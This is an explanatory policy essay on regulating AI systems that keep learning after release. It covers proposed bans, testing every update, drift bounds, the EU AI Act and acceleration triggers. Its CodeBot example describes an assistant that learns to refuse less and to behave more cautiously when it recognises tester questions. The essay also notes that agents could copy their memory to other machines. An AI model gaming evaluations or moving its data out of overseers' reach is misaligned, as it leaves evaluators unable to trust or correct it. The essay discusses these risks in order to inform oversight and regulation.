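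Developers could also avoid the ban without giving up what they learn from users. If the law forbade any change to the weights of a model in use, the developer of the invoice assistant could copy the weights on Friday, train the copy on the week's corrections over the weekend, and release it as a new model on Monday. Each model's weights would stay fixed while it was in use, and the accountants would notice little except that the assistant had learned from last week's corrections.

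Legislators could close this gap by forbidding all training on data from use, but that rule would be far more drastic. Developers could no longer train away faults that show up only in real work, such as Composer's habit of asking needless questions. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a developer could have one model read the sessions and write fictional tasks that resemble them, then train another model on those tasks. An inspector would have to determine whether the tasks were based on real sessions.

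Even a ban that stopped all learning from users might delay progress less than expected. Suppose a developer's model gains 2 doublings in the first month, the feedback ratio is 1.2 (each month's gain is 1.2 times the previous month's), and half of every month's gain comes from users. If the ban removes that half but leaves the ratio unchanged, the developer needs 13.3 months to reach the point it would have reached in 10. The delay is only 3.3 months because the monthly gains keep growing. To make them shrink, the ban would have to bring the ratio below one.

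A ban might slow improvement if AI systems learn something from real work that research cannot replace. If Tom Reed is right that they can't practise most jobs inside a laboratory, models cut off from their users would keep improving at programming but stall at most other work, and a ban would hold back general ability more than its critics expect. His argument is the best support for the third premise, although he doubts there would be an intelligence explosion to prevent. Even if he is right, the ban would also have to cover retraining between releases.

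### The case for acting early

Supporters of a ban don't have to show that a dangerous loop of self-improvement exists today, because an efficient way of learning might appear suddenly, and by then it could be too late to write a law.

AI has progressed suddenly before. MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold, which was roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. The draft warns that an invention which made much better use of fine-tuning could come with little warning. If it let AI learn as efficiently as people do, with no more computation, Greenblatt's calculation suggests that the AI would soon be vastly superhuman. Pooling what copies learn would increase the danger, since one update can change every copy at once.

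Another reason to act early is that a ban would take less from users now than it might later. Today it would deprive Composer's users of improvements of two or three per cent, and Keeta's customers of an agent about as good as the one it replaced. In five years, companies may rely on assistants with years of experience of their business, and they would fight any law that threatened to take that experience away. If a legislature waits until learning after release is clearly dangerous, companies may by then be unable to do without it.

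Even a ban that often fails can look worthwhile on this reasoning. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a sudden breakthrough causes a disaster 10,000 times as harmful as a year of the ban. The expected harm is then 100 times that of the ban, so preventing just one such disaster in a hundred would make up for the harm the ban does. Nobody knows the real figures, but even someone who doesn't expect runaway improvement can take this argument seriously.

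But the same calculation would justify almost any rule that slightly reduced the danger. Governments have limited time and political support, so they need to know which rule would reduce the danger most for the time and support it requires. A ban on learning after release does badly by that standard, because the company that invented the new method would almost certainly try it on its own staff's work before releasing anything. MIRI's draft gives more weight to sudden breakthroughs than any other proposal does, so it would restrict research into more efficient training methods, whether or not anybody has released a model that uses them.

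A laboratory could not easily teach an AI system everybody else's job on its own. A very efficient learner would need to work in hospitals, courts and accounts departments to learn what people there know. The precautionary argument for a ban is most persuasive here, because a ban would hinder that learning. It supports a narrow rule against pooled weight updates in general-purpose models that have shown they can learn new jobs quickly.

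A broad ban would do much more harm. It could forbid systems that have to keep learning because the world changes, such as Lyft's method of matching drivers with riders. MIRI's draft concedes that its definition of AI may be too broad and would need refining to leave out spellcheckers and image recognition.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, is similarly uncertain and opposes broad bans. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says much less is known about how far this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It favours some preparation now, partly because a public backlash against disruption could otherwise lead to badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans.

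### A changed model is an untested model

Another reason to restrict learning after release would hold even if no improvement ever led to another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains it with an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot. Before CodeBot's release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

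Six months later, CodeBot knows much more about breaking into computers, because security researchers have discussed vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. It also refuses less often. Users who objected to a refusal were usually professionals or annoyed programmers, so it learned that giving in satisfies people. It may also have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and to respond to them more cautiously. Nobody attacked CodeBot or intended these changes, but the evaluators' report no longer describes it accurately.

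The mechanism is catastrophic forgetting. CodeBot's learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new learning can erase its caution just as it can erase its knowledge of French. CodeBot is a thought experiment, and when the initiative published it in January 2026, no leading model was learning continually on a large scale. But users' ratings probably had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

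Notes are easier to correct than weights, but a rule that covered only weights would miss some of the risks that notes create. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the LessWrong series on continual learning, points out that after months of work an agent's memory contains long chains of events, each arising from the ones before. Testers would find it very hard to fake such a memory convincingly before release. An agent could also copy its notes, which are text files, to another machine far more easily than it could copy its weights.

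The same post considers whether an agent's goals might change. Developers can select training tasks carefully before release, but an agent that learns on the job learns whatever the job rewards. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become more manipulative. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the obvious signs that an AI wrote it. An agent might also notice that two of its goals conflict, settle the conflict in favour of one, and store that conclusion where it will affect all its later work. If many agents share a memory, the conclusion could spread. Most of this is reasoning by analogy so far. The post's main concern is updates that people can't read and that can make the agent arbitrarily different from the version evaluators tested.

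This case for restrictions is stronger than the one from recursive improvement because it doesn't depend on a forecast. An update can make a model worse just as easily when the feedback ratio is 0.5 as when it is 1.2. But this case supports milder restrictions. If the danger is that people are using an untested model, the remedy is to test it, and a ban is needed only if that can't be done.

### Testing every update

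The simplest alternative to a ban is to require tests before each update goes live. Whether this is practical depends on how rare the worst failures are and how often the model changes.

If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that CodeBot complies with fewer than one in 10,000 requests for malware, they would need 30,000 requests and no failures. Repeating this test for an update every five hours would take 144,000 trials a day. A program could run them, but experts who spend days thinking up new attacks could not keep up. With weekly updates, the test would take about 4,300 trials a day, and people would have time to look at the results.

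Testing can also go wrong over many rounds. The Oxford initiative warns that if CodeBot learns from its conversations with testers, it may learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. Testers can avoid that by using a copy with learning switched off, but selection is harder to avoid. If a company releases only the versions that pass, over hundreds of rounds it will favour whatever helps a model to pass, including an ability to tell when it is being tested.

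Frequent automatic tests therefore need to be combined with occasional thorough tests by people. A regulator could require the thorough tests at fixed intervals, or whenever the model changes by more than a certain amount.

### Limiting how far a model may change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the second of those options a drift bound. The developer measures how far the model has moved from the version that evaluators tested, and passing a set limit triggers a new evaluation. The developer could, for example, use Shenfeld and colleagues' measure of how far a model's word choices have shifted during training.

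The limit has to apply to the total change since the last full test. If it applied only to each update, a developer could make 370 small updates in eleven weeks and end up with a very different model without breaking the rule.

An average can also hide the change that matters most. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a request for malware. If CodeBot goes from always refusing such requests to always granting them, 99.999% of its conversations stay the same. So a drift bound would need separate measurements for the behaviours regulators care about most. The initiative hopes that researchers will one day be able to check the inside of the network instead, though the tools for this don't exist yet. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, for example, they could check those features after every batch of updates.

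The initiative also suggests detailed logs of what a model has learned, and designs that separate the parts responsible for safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Removable adapters already offer some separation, but an attached adapter can still change how the whole model behaves.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to keep learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For example, a hiring tool might favour certain applicants and then treat the company's decision to hire them as evidence that it was right. The requirement is meant to stop systems from reinforcing their own mistakes and doesn't address runaway improvement.

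Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. But a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. In effect, a developer can get approval for a range of future learning in advance. That should work reasonably well for a credit model that adjusts a few hundred numbers to new repayment data, but it is much harder to predict what a language model will learn from a million conversations.

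These articles would not apply to most of the products in this debate, because the Act does not normally classify a coding agent or an invoice assistant as high-risk. As adopted, the Act set their starting dates at 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of hiring tools may already have to comply, depending on whether the postponement took effect.

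### Triggers tied to acceleration

Tests and drift bounds address changes in models after release, but they would not stop a frozen model from helping to build its successor. Regulating recursive improvement requires measuring what AI contributes to AI research.

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers who sign an agreement for federal testing before release to disclose, on request, how much AI contributed to building the model. This could include an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review. The testers would also have to examine whether the model can carry out AI research on its own.

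Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The bill itself would not slow anything down, and a developer that signs no testing agreement would not have to disclose anything.

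A trigger would add a consequence, such as requiring a developer to pause certain work if AI had doubled its rate of progress, which is close to the threshold Anthropic has set for itself. A trigger would cover more than a ban on learning from users, because it would apply whether the gains came from customers' data, better algorithms or research by frozen models. But it is hard to choose the signal. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to set such thresholds, there is no consensus on what should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

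Measurement also takes time. If the feedback ratio were 1.2 a month, progress would become nearly 60% faster during an assessment as long as METR's eleven weeks. Regulators would therefore have to set the trigger well below the level they consider dangerous, and it would sometimes go off for harmless reasons, such as a one-off gain from a new training method.

MIRI's draft agreement relies mainly on limits to training. MIRI wrote that these limits would not be enough once AI could do a substantial part of AI development. Governments would then also have to control what existing models are used for, which would be far more intrusive. In August 2025, MIRI thought models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. It would probably have to revise that judgement after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

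When a trigger goes off, the restrictions on a developer should depend on what is causing the acceleration. If training on customers' data were the cause, it would make sense to halt that training. If the cause were the company's own research agents, as METR's findings suggest, a regulator could do more by limiting the computing power those agents may use for experiments that no person has reviewed.
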